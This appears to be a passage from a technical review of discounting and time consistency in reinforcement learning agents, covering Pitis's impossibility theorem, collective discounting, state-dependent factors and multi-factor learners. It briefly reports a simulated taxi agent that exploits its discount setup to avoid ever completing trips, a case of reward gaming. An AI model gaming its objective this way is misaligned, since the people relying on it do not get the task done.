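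Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, looked for such behaviour in a simulated planning agent that knew its environment. At every step the agent could take a reward of 4 or move towards a reward of 1,000 that took six steps to reach. With exponential discounting, the agent took no inconsistent actions at any of the ten discount factors tested. With hyperbolic discounting, it acted inconsistently on all 200 steps at one of the eleven settings tested, k = 1.8. At that setting it kept planning to take the 4 now and set off for the 1,000 on the next step, and it collected 792 in total, while a patient agent collected 33,000.

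This simulation illustrates endless postponement but is poor evidence about when it occurs. Under the hyperbolic formula with k = 1.8, setting off at once is worth about 100 and taking the reward of 4 first is worth about 89, so the agent should have set off at once. The agent also became more patient as k rose, although the formula implies it should become less patient, so the program's parameter may not have been the formula's k.

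If discounting is nearly consistent, there is a limit to the damage. Lattimore and Hutter define the agent's *regret* as the value of the best plan at the start minus the value of what the agent actually does, both judged with the starting weights. They measure the distance between two lists of weights by adding up the absolute differences at all the dates that both lists cover. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

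regret ≤ ε + (distance between the first list and the list at step n) + (sum of the distances between successive lists up to step n),

where n is the step by which the original plan has, on average, no more than ε of its value left to collect. Rounding errors in an exponential agent's weights therefore do little harm. Nor does ignoring everything beyond some fixed distance, provided that the distance is large enough.

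The bound cannot be much improved in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that can start a steady income at any step and whose lists differ by only δ. It gives no weight to the current step's reward, so it always prefers to wait one more step for very slightly better terms. It loses roughly δ for every step it waits, almost as much as the bound allows.

The bound guarantees little in the running example. Multiplying the list used at step k by 0.8^k brings the lists closer together without changing any of the agent's choices. Even so, the distances between successive lists add up to about 2.3, while a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 6.

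### Work and play

When each discount factor applies to its own kind of reward, an agent can postpone even without a growing prize or an initial penalty. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with the same two factors, 0.5 and 0.9. At each step, an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted by a factor of 0.5 per step, or works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. It adds the two values together.

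| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. Replacing work with play at the present step gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. Doing the same at the next step, judged from now, gains 0.25 and loses 0.27. So the agent plays now and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step, the comparison is again 0.5 against 0.3, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

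The agent's situation is the same at every step, so to carry out the best plan, which is to play once and then work forever, it would have to remember whether it has already played. Pitis puts this in terms of *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. An ordinary decision problem with Markovian rewards and a constant discount factor below 1 always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. An agent following such a policy cannot play once and then work forever here, so no single set of Markovian rewards can make that plan the unique best one.

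### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose that an agent combines several objectives, which may be its own or may belong to different people whom it serves. Each objective ranks possible futures in a way that is rational and time-consistent on its own. Pitis asks whether the combined ranking can meet four conditions:

- *Expected utility.* The combined ranking obeys the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for choice under risk, so the agent can represent it by a numerical value and compare gambles by their average value.
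- *Dynamic consistency.* The agent prefers an action followed by plan A to the same action followed by plan B if and only if it will prefer A to B once it has taken the action.
- *Pareto indifference.* If every objective is indifferent between two futures, so is the agent.
- *Technical conditions.* The method of combining works for any set of objectives, including conflicting ones with different discount factors, and every objective makes some difference to the result.

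No combined ranking meets all four conditions. The proof uses two earlier results. The first is that expected utility and dynamic consistency together imply a Bellman equation, in which the value of an action followed by a plan is a reward plus a discount factor times the value of the plan from the next state. This equation holds for each objective, with factors γ₁ and γ₂, and for the agent as a whole, with some factor γ. The second, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, is that under expected utility and Pareto indifference, the agent's value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values (plus a constant), with the same weights w₁ and w₂ in every state.

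Now compare two plans, A and B, that the agent could follow after one and the same action. Let Δ₁ be how much better A is than B under the first objective, judged from the next state, and Δ₂ the same under the second. There are two ways to work out how much better A is for the agent before it acts. It can discount each objective's difference at that objective's own rate and then add them up, or it can add them up first and discount the sum at γ. The immediate reward is the same in both plans and cancels. The two answers must agree:

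w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

We can choose two plans that have equal value under the first objective but not under the second. Then Δ₁ = 0, and the equation reduces to γ₂ = γ. Swapping the roles of the objectives gives γ₁ = γ. Both objectives must therefore share the agent's discount factor, which contradicts the condition that the method should work for any set of objectives.

Lotteries provide the plans needed for the proof. Suppose the first objective ranks plan A above C and C above B, while the second ranks them in reverse order. With the right odds, a lottery between A and B is as good as C under the first objective. If different odds are needed to make a lottery as good as C under the second objective, the original lottery is better or worse than C under that objective.

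The equation also shows what goes wrong in the work-and-play example. At the first step, the agent weights the value of everything after that step by 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. When it plans again at the second step, both weights are 1. As in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the new weights are not proportional to the old ones.

### One stream shared by a group

In Pitis's setting, each objective can have its own rewards. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves a related theorem for a group whose members all receive the same stream of rewards, just as both discount factors in the running example apply to the same stream. The members may be people, or competing motives within one person. Each member discounts exponentially, but their discount factors differ, and they may get different benefits from the same amount.

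Jackson and Yariv ask for a smooth collective value function that is Pareto efficient and time-consistent. *Pareto efficiency* means that if every member prefers one stream to another, the group does too. Time consistency means that the group's ranking of two streams doesn't change when the same payment is put in front of both, delaying each by a step, and doesn't depend on any other periods in which the streams are identical. They prove that such a function must use the discount factor of one of the members. If no two members share a factor, it must rank all streams as that member does, so the group has a dictator. Any method that respects unanimity and takes account of more than one member is therefore inconsistent in their sense. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2015) is the published version of the theorem.

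By a result of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, time consistency in this sense requires the group to discount exponentially with a single factor γ. The rest of the proof shows that if γ belongs to none of the members, the group will sometimes reject a change that all of them want. The idea is simplest if value is proportional to amount. Add γ² to the stream now, subtract 2γ at the next step, and add 1 at the step after that. A member with discount factor x values this change at

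γ² − 2γx + x² = (x − γ)²,

which is positive for everyone, since nobody has x = γ. The group values it at zero. If the first payment is then slightly smaller, every member still wants the change and the group turns it down.

The earlier choice between 135 in one step, and 45 now plus 100 in two steps, had much the same form. The pair was worth more than the single reward under factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but less under the compromise factor of 0.7. An agent that replaces its two factors with 0.7 therefore keeps to its plans but sometimes picks an option that is worse under both original factors. The construction needs three dates. Jackson and Yariv point out that with only two, the average factor would also satisfy unanimity.

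Using a different fixed discount curve does not help either. Jackson and Yariv also prove that if all members benefit equally from a given amount, and those benefits have no upper or lower limit, the only collective discount functions that respect unanimity are weighted averages of the members' own, so the group either follows a single discount factor or is present-biased. In their example, a couple with factors of 0.5 and 0.8 jointly prefers 10 units of benefit today to 15 tomorrow, but prefers the 15 if both options are delayed by a day.

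Majority voting can also fail by producing cyclic preferences. Suppose three members, with discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1, vote between pairs of three streams. The first stream is a steady income over three steps. The second differs from it by +1, −6 and +6 at the three steps, and the third by +2, −6 and +3. If each member votes for the stream with the higher discounted total, a majority prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

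| Member's factor | Steady income | Second stream | Third stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Two of the three members prefer the second stream to the steady income, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the steady income to the third, so majority voting produces a cycle. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist in any group of three or more with a common benefit function, unless a majority share the same discount factor. Unlike a median voter on a single left-to-right scale, the member with the middle discount factor does not decide the outcome.

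### What a critic can reject

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency conflates several properties. *Stationarity* means that, at a single moment, the ranking of two streams does not change if both are delayed by one step and preceded by the same payment. *Time invariance* means that the group ranks future streams the same way at every moment, as it does under sliding discounting. *Time consistency* itself means that a plan that is best now is still best later. Any two of these properties imply the third.

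On this reading, Jackson and Yariv prove that a group that gives weight to more than one member cannot be stationary. Such a group will therefore sometimes change its plans if it is time-invariant, meaning that it restarts the same weights at every step. It can keep to its plans only if the weights on its members shift over time in one particular way. The objection seems correct, and it agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which allows any discount curve as long as later weights are rescaled copies of the first. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge in a footnote that their definition matches the usual one when the group evaluates streams in the same way in each period.

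Pitis's theorem contains a similar assumption. Its set-up, rather than any of its four conditions, requires the agent to rank futures without regard to how it reached its present state. Pitis drops this assumption to restore consistency.

So the agent can either restart or carry something over from the past, and there are arguments for both. Pitis argues against consistency over long periods, because a consistent agent lets its preferences at the first step control all later steps. If the steps are generations, the living would have to carry out their ancestors' wishes.

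Millner and Heal argue the other side with a story about twins. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and on their sixtieth birthday a planner divides an inheritance equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha has of hers. A planner who again gives the twins equal weight, and looks only at the future, would now take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. That seems unfair, since Ada has already benefited from her spending.

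The argument about generations is strongest when somebody new, with claims of their own, takes over the decision. It is weak in the work-and-play example, where working forever is worth 3 and playing forever is worth 1 by the agent's own weights at every step. Re-planning leaves the agent worse off by the standards of every step, not only the first.

A critic might also reject one of Pitis's other conditions. If there is one correct discount factor for all objectives, the conflict disappears, but Pitis leaves open whether there is. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all objectives are evaluated with the same probabilities, and it fails if the objectives come from people who disagree about the facts. One could also give up unanimity and use a single compromise discount factor. The resulting agent is simple and consistent, but it sometimes rejects an option that is better by every one of its objectives.

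### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. They described the experiment in their working paper and published it in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, took part in six sessions and each made 38 choices. They earned $39 on average, plus $5 for showing up.

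In Jackson and Yariv's experiment, tokens of three colours stood for payments at three dates, so nobody had to wait for money. They gave each member of an imaginary group of three a discount factor by setting exchange rates for the tokens. For a member with factor δ, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one δ cents and a grey one δ² cents. In each round, a subject chose between two streams of tokens for the group. The software then paired the subjects, gave each a random role in the group, and paid each one what the partner's choice had given to that role, so a subject's choice affected only the partner's pay.

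In one pair of choices, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 cents whatever happened.

| Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 at the first date | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 at the second date | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 at the second date | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 at the third date | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

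A subject who wants the largest total takes the 105 in the early choice and the 160 in the later one, which is a present-biased pattern. More than a third of subjects chose this way. Across all such pairs of choices, 75 percent of subjects were present-biased and only one subject (less than 2 percent) was always consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or showed a mixture of inconsistencies. Jackson and Yariv calculate that random choices would almost never produce so many present-biased subjects.

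They also estimated the subjects' goals. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total payoff, and the others also disliked unequal payoffs to some degree. Those who disliked inequality most tended to show the mixed pattern.

Because the experiment used tokens, no subject had to wait, so their own impatience cannot explain the results. The inconsistency must come from how they combined other people's payoffs. But using tokens also limits what the experiment can show about decisions over time. In the main sessions, subjects saw the members' payoffs in cents, without tokens or discount factors, so they were in effect choosing how to divide money between people. Choices in control sessions that displayed the tokens and factors were statistically indistinguishable. No subject made a plan and returned to it later. The two choices in a pair differed in how far off the payments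 were, so the experiment measured present bias in choices for a group, not how often subjects would abandon a plan they had made for the group.

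## Do state-dependent discount factors make plans inconsistent?

An agent whose discount factor depends on its state can keep to its plans just as well as an agent with a single constant factor. Suppose a delivery robot discounts by 0.9 per step when its battery is full and by 0.5 when it is nearly empty. The robot is more patient when the battery is full, and its plan can allow for this from the start. Preferences become inconsistent when the discount rate depends on a reward's distance from the present, but not when it depends on the date or the state. Benthall and Lujan's summary of Strotz's result, that discount rates which vary with time make preferences inconsistent, is therefore right only in the first case.

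A state can include the date, the battery level or the number of steps left before a deadline, because these facts about a future moment are the same whether the agent considers them in advance or when that moment arrives. A reward's distance from the present, however, shrinks as the agent approaches it.

### Multiplying the factors along a path

In its most general form, a state-dependent discount factor γ(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The Bellman equation for the best plan becomes

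V(s) = maxₐ E[r(s, a, s′) + γ(s, a, s′)V(s′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states. If the agent follows a path on which the successive factors are γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, …, the rewards on that path are worth

r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + γ₀γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

The product of the discount factors along the path replaces the power γ^t. With factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 have weights 0.9, 0.45 and 0.405. After the agent takes the first step, those rewards have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.45. Each new weight is the old one divided by 0.9, so the weights keep the same ratios, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires for time consistency.

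The same argument works at any later point. If a path leads to state s at step k, its value from the start is

(rewards before step k, with their weights) + γ₀γ₁…γₖ₋₁ × (value of what follows from s).

The choice at s does not affect the first part, and the product in the second part is a fixed number. If the product is positive, the continuation that is best once the agent is in s is also the best one to plan for at the start. If one of the factors is zero, the agent at the start is indifferent to what follows, so it has no preference that a later choice could contradict. The agent may reach many states by chance, each with its own product, but it can choose the best continuation for each state separately.

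### A plan covers every state

Suppose the robot can choose between a reward of 1 at step T and a reward of 1.3 at step T+1. With a full battery at step T, it values the later reward at 1.17 and waits. With a nearly empty battery, it values the later reward at 0.65 and takes the earlier one. Its best plan at any earlier step is therefore to wait if the battery is full at step T and otherwise take the reward of 1.

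A robot that expected a full battery but finds it nearly empty will take the smaller reward. It has new information about its battery level, but it is still following its original plan, which already assigned that action to that state.

### What consistent preferences imply

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what form of discounting follows from rationality alone. The paper considers an agent that ranks *prospects*, each of which is a starting state together with a policy for everything afterwards. The ranking may depend on the past only through the current state. It must satisfy seven axioms. Five of them, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, reappear in Pitis's impossibility theorem. The other two are:

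- The agent is indifferent between two policies that would produce exactly the same behaviour.
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another is worth almost as much as following the first policy forever, once n is large enough.

Pitis proves that the value U of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π must have the form

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

with Γ(s, a) always positive. To see why, fix s and a. Before acting, the agent ranks the follow-up policies by the value on the left, and after acting it ranks them by the expected value on the right. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings identical, including their rankings of lotteries between policies. Two value scales that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The difference in zero points is the reward R(s, a), and the ratio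 of the units is the discount factor Γ(s, a). Nothing in the argument makes that ratio the same for every state and action.

A constant discount factor cannot represent some reasonable preferences. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50.

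Suppose also that the best plan is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high one, and that delaying it by one step lowers its value by 10 on either path. With a constant factor γ, one step on a path is worth (1−γ) times the value of staying there forever, so a one-step delay loses (1−γ) times the gap in value between the best plan and staying forever. This gap is 80 on the middle path and only 20 on the high path, so no single γ gives a loss of 10 on both. A factor of 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high path does. With a constant factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 would imply that staying forever is worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path. Pitis reports these values, which put the two paths in the wrong order.

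An observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot tell a state-dependent discount factor from a constant one. For any constant γ below 1, Pitis shows how to choose new rewards that leave the best policy and its values unchanged. The new rewards change only the values of inferior policies, such as staying on the middle or high path. This matters if an agent cannot find the best policy and has to choose among inferior ones.

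State-dependent discount factors do not solve the problem of the agent that keeps playing and never works, because Pitis's later impossibility theorem holds even when every factor varies with the state and action.

### Discount factors as part of the task

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) had already proposed, for practical reasons, discount factors that depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. In this scheme, a designer can describe the environment once and then define many tasks in it, each with its own rewards and discount factors between 0 and 1.

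A factor of zero marks the end of a task. White describes a chain of three states, where moving right from the last state completes the task and returns the agent to the first. Setting the factor to 0 on that transition and 1 on all others stops later rewards from counting towards the completed task, without an artificial end state. Attaching the zero to the first state instead would wrongly end the task when the agent moves left into that state from the second.

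White's discount factor can depend on the state the agent lands in, which Pitis's theorem does not allow. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X, with a transition factor of 0.9, or to state Y, with a factor of 0.5. One policy would earn 1 in X and nothing in Y, and another would earn 1.3 in Y and nothing in X. Before acting, the agent values the first policy at 0.45 and the second at 0.325. After acting, but before seeing where it has landed, it values them at 0.5 and 0.65. This reversal violates Pitis's consistency axiom, but it does not affect behaviour, because the agent makes no choice until it sees where it has landed, and its best policy collects the 1 in X and the 1.3 in Y.

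### Factors above 1

An agent with a discount factor above 1 gives more weight to later rewards than to present ones. Pitis allows this in some states, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. The economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had derived similar equations but concluded that no factor can exceed 1, because repeating the same action forever could then have infinite value. Pitis replies that some actions cannot be repeated forever, just as a chess player cannot make the same opening move on every turn.

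Stachurski and Zhang (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, state how much discounting is needed when the discount factor depends on outside circumstances that the agent cannot influence. For some number of steps n, the expected product of the next n factors must be below 1, whatever the starting state. If rewards are also bounded and some technical conditions hold, an optimal policy exists and the usual algorithms find it. Bellman's principle of optimality holds too, which means that a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses the best action in every state, given the optimal values of the states that may follow. In many cases the theory fails if the discounting requirement is not met.

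For a finite number of states, the condition is easy to check using a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the discount factor in state i times the probability of moving from i to j. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, which gives the long-run growth rate of the expected products of discount factors, must be below 1. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (Toda, 2021) gives a shorter proof, which also covers factors that depend on the next state. The proof tracks the error in each state's value separately, instead of using only the largest error. Sargent and Stachurski's textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) has a chapter on the topic.

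One of Stachurski and Zhang's examples comes from a model of government spending by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo. The discount factor starts at 1.02, stays there at each step with probability p, and otherwise drops permanently to a value below 1. The condition holds if 1.02p is below 1, and the model uses values of p up to 0.82. If p is 0.82 and the lower factor is 0.99, the expected weight of a delayed reward rises with delay to about 1.06 at six steps, then falls, and is below 1 from the seventeenth step on.

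Benthall and Lujan describe the condition as a factor below 1 "on average in the long run", but the condition can fail even when the ordinary average is below 1. Suppose the factor is 1.1 in one state and 0.8 in another, and the agent spends half its time in each. The average is 0.95 however often the state changes. But if the probability of staying in the same state is above 6/7, long runs of 1.1 make the expected product of the factors grow without limit, and the condition fails.

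### What an observer finds

Now let the two factors be 0.5 and 0.9, one for each state. The agent knows which state it is in, but an observer does not and considers both equally likely. The observer expects a reward one step away to have a weight of 0.7. The expected weight at two steps depends on how long the states last.

| How the state changes | D(1) | D(2) | D(10) | One-step factor at long delays |
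|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn at every step | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.028 | 0.7 |
| Stays the same with probability 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.514 | 0.060 | 0.769 |
| Never changes | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.175 | 0.9 |

In the middle row, an agent that starts with the factor 0.5 has an expected next factor of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, which gives a two-step weight of 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. An agent that starts with 0.9 has an expected next factor of 0.82 and a two-step weight of 0.738. The average of the two weights is 0.514.

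Stachurski and Zhang derive a general rule for factors that follow a simple random process, and it applies here. The expected two-step weight is the square of the mean factor plus the covariance between successive factors. The covariance is 0.04(2p−1), where p is the probability that the state stays the same. It is zero when the state is redrawn, 0.024 when p = 0.8, and 0.04 when the state never changes. If the state usually switches, with p = 0.2, the two-step weight is 0.466, and the second step of delay reduces the weight by a larger proportion than the first.

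An observer who averages over persistent states will find a discount rate that declines with delay, even though the agent is consistent in both states. The rate declines because, at long delays, the average comes mostly from agents that have spent many steps in the patient state. If the observer treated this average as one agent's discount function and assumed that it restarted at every step, they would predict a preference reversal that the agent's plan does not contain.

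The observer may also see choices that look like reversals. Suppose the state stays the same with probability 0.8 and, two steps before T, an agent in the patient state must name one date for its reward. It values the reward of 1 at step T at 0.738 and the reward of 1.3 at step T+1 at about 0.759, so it names the later date. There is a 32 percent chance that it will be in the impatient state at step T, and if it is free to choose again, it will take the reward of 1. An agent that starts in the impatient state names the earlier date and has the same 32 percent chance of later preferring to wait. These apparent reversals go in both directions, while a present-biased agent with a fixed discount function switches only towards the earlier reward.

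Offering an agent the chance to commit is another way to tell the two apart. In the patient state, the agent values the freedom to decide at step T at about 0.829, more than it values either fixed date, so it would give up some reward to keep that freedom. A sophisticated agent that expects to abandon its current plan may instead give up some reward to commit to that plan.

### Applying the current factor to the whole future

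A state-dependent agent becomes inconsistent if it applies its current state's factor to every future step. A designer might create such an agent by training one set of values with the factor 0.5 and another with 0.9, and letting the current state decide which set to use. In the patient state, the agent discounts a reward t steps away by 0.9^t, even though it may soon enter the impatient state and switch to 0.5^t.

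When the agent plans from the patient state, it values waiting for the 1.3 at 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 as of step T, so it plans to wait even if it is in the impatient state then. But if it is in the impatient state at step T, it values the later reward at only 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 and takes the 1. It has changed the action for a state that its plan already covered. The agent that multiplies factors along the path would have used 0.5 for that step from the beginning, and so would have planned to take the 1.

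The agent is inconsistent but not present-biased. Its discount function is exponential at any one moment, so its answers to questions asked on a single day would show nothing unusual. It is inconsistent because it switches to a different exponential function whenever the state changes. If the agent foresaw this, it would give up some reward to commit to waiting. Two steps before T in the patient state, a guaranteed wait is worth 0.948, while leaving the choice open is worth 0.904.

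### Steering towards a discount factor

When an agent's actions affect its discount factor, it has a reason to seek out some factors and avoid others. If the rewards after the next step are worth 10, a factor of 0.9 makes them worth 9 now and a factor of 0.5 makes them worth 5. The agent would give up to 4 units of immediate reward to get the higher factor. If those later rewards are worth −10 instead, the lower factor is better because it gives the losses less weight.

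A designer can therefore change the agent's behaviour by adding a constant to every reward. In an endless task with a constant discount factor, this makes no difference, because it raises the value of every plan by the same amount. But suppose the agent can stay forever in a state with factor 0.9 or in one with factor 0.5, and that both give −1 per step. The first is worth −10 and the second −2, so the agent chooses the second. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the values become 10 and 2, and the agent chooses the first.

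White shows how this can go wrong with a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step carries a penalty of 1, with extra penalties for turning. In one version, the discount factor is zero whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger on board. The taxi collects the passenger, drives one square away and then returns, because penalties after its return don't count. Going back carries a total penalty of 2.6, less than that of the trip to the destination, so the taxi stays near the pickup point indefinitely. Its behaviour is time-consistent even though it never completes a trip.

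Moving the zero discount factor to the pickup action makes the taxi deliver the passenger, but the taxi ignores which way it will be facing after the pickup, and its turns bring the total cost to 8. If the pickup has a factor of 0.1 instead, the taxi gives some weight to the rest of the trip and approaches from a better direction, which reduces the cost to 7.7.

Whether it is a fault for an agent to seek or avoid states because of their discount factors depends on what the factor represents. If it is the agent's chance of surviving the next step, an agent with good prospects should look for safer states. If the designer lowers the factor in some states only to make learning more stable, the agent is responding to a side effect of the training method.

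*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses state-dependent factors for this second purpose and reports a related problem in training. A neural network learns the factor for each state. If it is trained in the obvious way, by minimising the difference between the estimated value of a state and the target r + γ(s)V(s′), it can reduce this difference by adjusting how much the uncertain estimate V(s′) counts, without learning anything useful about the state. In a simulated navigation task, the learned factors became almost identical across states, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. A variant that tested the factors on held-out data settled at 0.9, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments.

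Wang and colleagues instead train the discount factor to match a return calculated over several steps with a separate reference discount factor, which the network cannot directly change. The standard deviation in the navigation task then rose to about 0.022. With the same underlying algorithm, the average score in a simulated walking task was 6,908 with the learned factor and 5,371 with a fixed one. In the navigation task, the scores were 28.25 with the learned factor and 27.82 with the fixed one, and this difference is smaller than the reported spread of either score.

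Wang and colleagues' convergence proofs cover a discount factor that varies between states but stays fixed during learning. While the network is still changing the factors, the agent's objective changes too, so a plan that was best under the old factors may not be best under the new ones. Wang and colleagues show that the values change only gradually if the factors do, but they do not prove that the full system converges.

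## How do learning agents use several discount factors at once?

An agent can learn a separate set of values for each discount factor and combine them whenever it chooses an action. Each set satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation with a constant discount factor, but the combined values do not. The combined values are correct only if all the sets describe the same future behaviour. Combining them does not by itself make the agent keep to its plans.

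### Learning from one step at a time

*Temporal-difference learning* estimates values by making a small correction after every step. Suppose an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward r. It already has an estimate V(s), and r + γV(s′) is a slightly better-informed one, because it includes a reward that the agent has now seen. The difference is the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

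and the agent adds a fraction of it to V(s). With γ = 0.9, V(s) = 2, V(s′) = 4 and no reward, the error is 1.6. An agent that corrects by a tenth of the error raises V(s) to 2.16.

Many agents learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The correction also needs an action for the next state. *Q-learning* uses the next action with the highest estimated value, while *SARSA* (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the one the agent actually takes. This difference matters for an agent with several discount factors, because the action with the highest estimated value may depend on the discount factor.

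### Many small learners with one vote

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled an animal as a collection of many small learners, which they called µAgents. Each µAgent has its own discount factor, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its own table of values. It also keeps its own guess about the current state of the world. The animal as a whole acts and learns as follows:

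1. For every available action, each µAgent estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the state that the action leads to.
2. The agent adds up these estimates, with equal weight for every µAgent, and picks an action with a probability proportional to its total.
3. Each µAgent observes the outcome, computes a temporal-difference error with its own discount factor, and corrects its own table.

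To find out how the whole agent discounts, Kurth-Nelson and Redish used a test that the psychologist James Mazur had designed for animals. The agent chooses between a lever that gives a small reward after a delay d₁ and one that gives a larger reward after a longer delay d₂. The experimenter varies d₂ until the agent presses both levers equally often. If the larger reward is twice the smaller one, a hyperbolic agent is indifferent when 1/(1+kd₁) = 2/(1+kd₂), which gives

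d₂ = 2d₁ + 1/k.

Each extra second of d₁ therefore adds two seconds to d₂, compared with only one for an exponential agent. In the simulations, the slope equaled the ratio of the rewards, so the agent as a whole was hyperbolic even though every µAgent was exponential. A few dozen µAgents were enough for a close approximation. The overall curve fell more slowly when more of them had factors near 1, and faster when more had factors near 0.

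Kurth-Nelson and Redish show that a single learner with a hyperbolic discount function can end up discounting exponentially, depending on how the wait for a reward is divided into states. If the wait is one state that lasts ten steps, a learner with the k = 1 hyperbola multiplies the reward by 1/11. If the wait is ten states of one step each, the learner multiplies the reward by 1/2 ten times, for a total of 1/1,024, which is exponential discounting with a factor of 0.5.

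The separate tables are also necessary. When all the µAgents shared one table, the agent again discounted exponentially over a chain of states. This is because sharing a table averages the discount factors, instead of averaging the discount curves as separate tables do. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, for example, one µAgent would pull a shared value towards 0.5 times the value of the next state and the other towards 0.9 times, so it would settle at 0.7 times.

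Another approach imitates hyperbolic discounting with one learner whose discount factor depends on its value estimate. Kobayashi (2021), in *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework*, lowers the factor in high-value states and learns rewards and punishments separately. This agent balanced a simulated pole better than one with a constant factor of 0.99, but was worse at swinging up a jointed arm. Schultheis and colleagues point out that such methods account for time only through the size of the value, so they cannot find the best policy for a particular discount function.

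### One network with an output for each factor

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues replaced the separate learners with a single neural network:

1. Shared layers turn the current situation, such as the image on a game screen, into a list of numbers.
2. For each discount factor γᵢ, a small output layer turns this list into values Qᵢ(s, a) for all the actions.
3. Training corrects each output with a temporal-difference error that uses its own factor.
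4. To act, the agent adds up the outputs with fixed weights and takes the action with the highest total.

The weights approximate the integral that turns exponential curves into a hyperbola. The method cuts the range of discount factors into strips and adds them up:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σᵢ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) w(γᵢ) Qᵢ(s, a),

where w(γ) is the density of weight at γ. Training can become unstable when a factor is very close to 1, so the designer sets a maximum and loses the part of the integral above it. This loss can be large. In the first test environment, lowering the maximum from 0.999 to 0.99 increased the mean squared error of the values from 0.002 to 0.233.

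In that environment, Pathworld, the agent's only decision is which of several paths to follow to the end. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. In each evaluation episode, the simulator draws a hazard rate from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, which sets the agent's risk of dying at each step. The average value of path i is therefore i/(1+0.05i²), which a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 should predict.

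| Hazard in the environment | Discounting | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Exponential distribution, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Exponential distribution, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| Exponential distribution, mean 0.05 | Best single factor tested | 0.566 |
| Uniform distribution, same mean | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.235 |
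| Uniform distribution, same mean | Single factor, 0.975 | 0.266 |

The hyperbolic agent is far more accurate when its k matches the environment. It is less accurate than the best single factor when k is half the true value, and only slightly more accurate than the single factor 0.975 when the hazard follows a uniform distribution.

An agent can also choose well with inaccurate values. Fedus and colleagues note that an agent with a discount factor of 0.975 chooses the right path. It picks path 4, which it values at 2.67, although paths 4 and 5 both have a true value of 2.22. Its errors would matter if path 4 were closed or if it had to compare the paths with another reward.

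### Video games

Fedus and colleagues then tested the method on Atari 2600 games, a standard benchmark at the time. They added it to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. The hyperbolic version scored higher than Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

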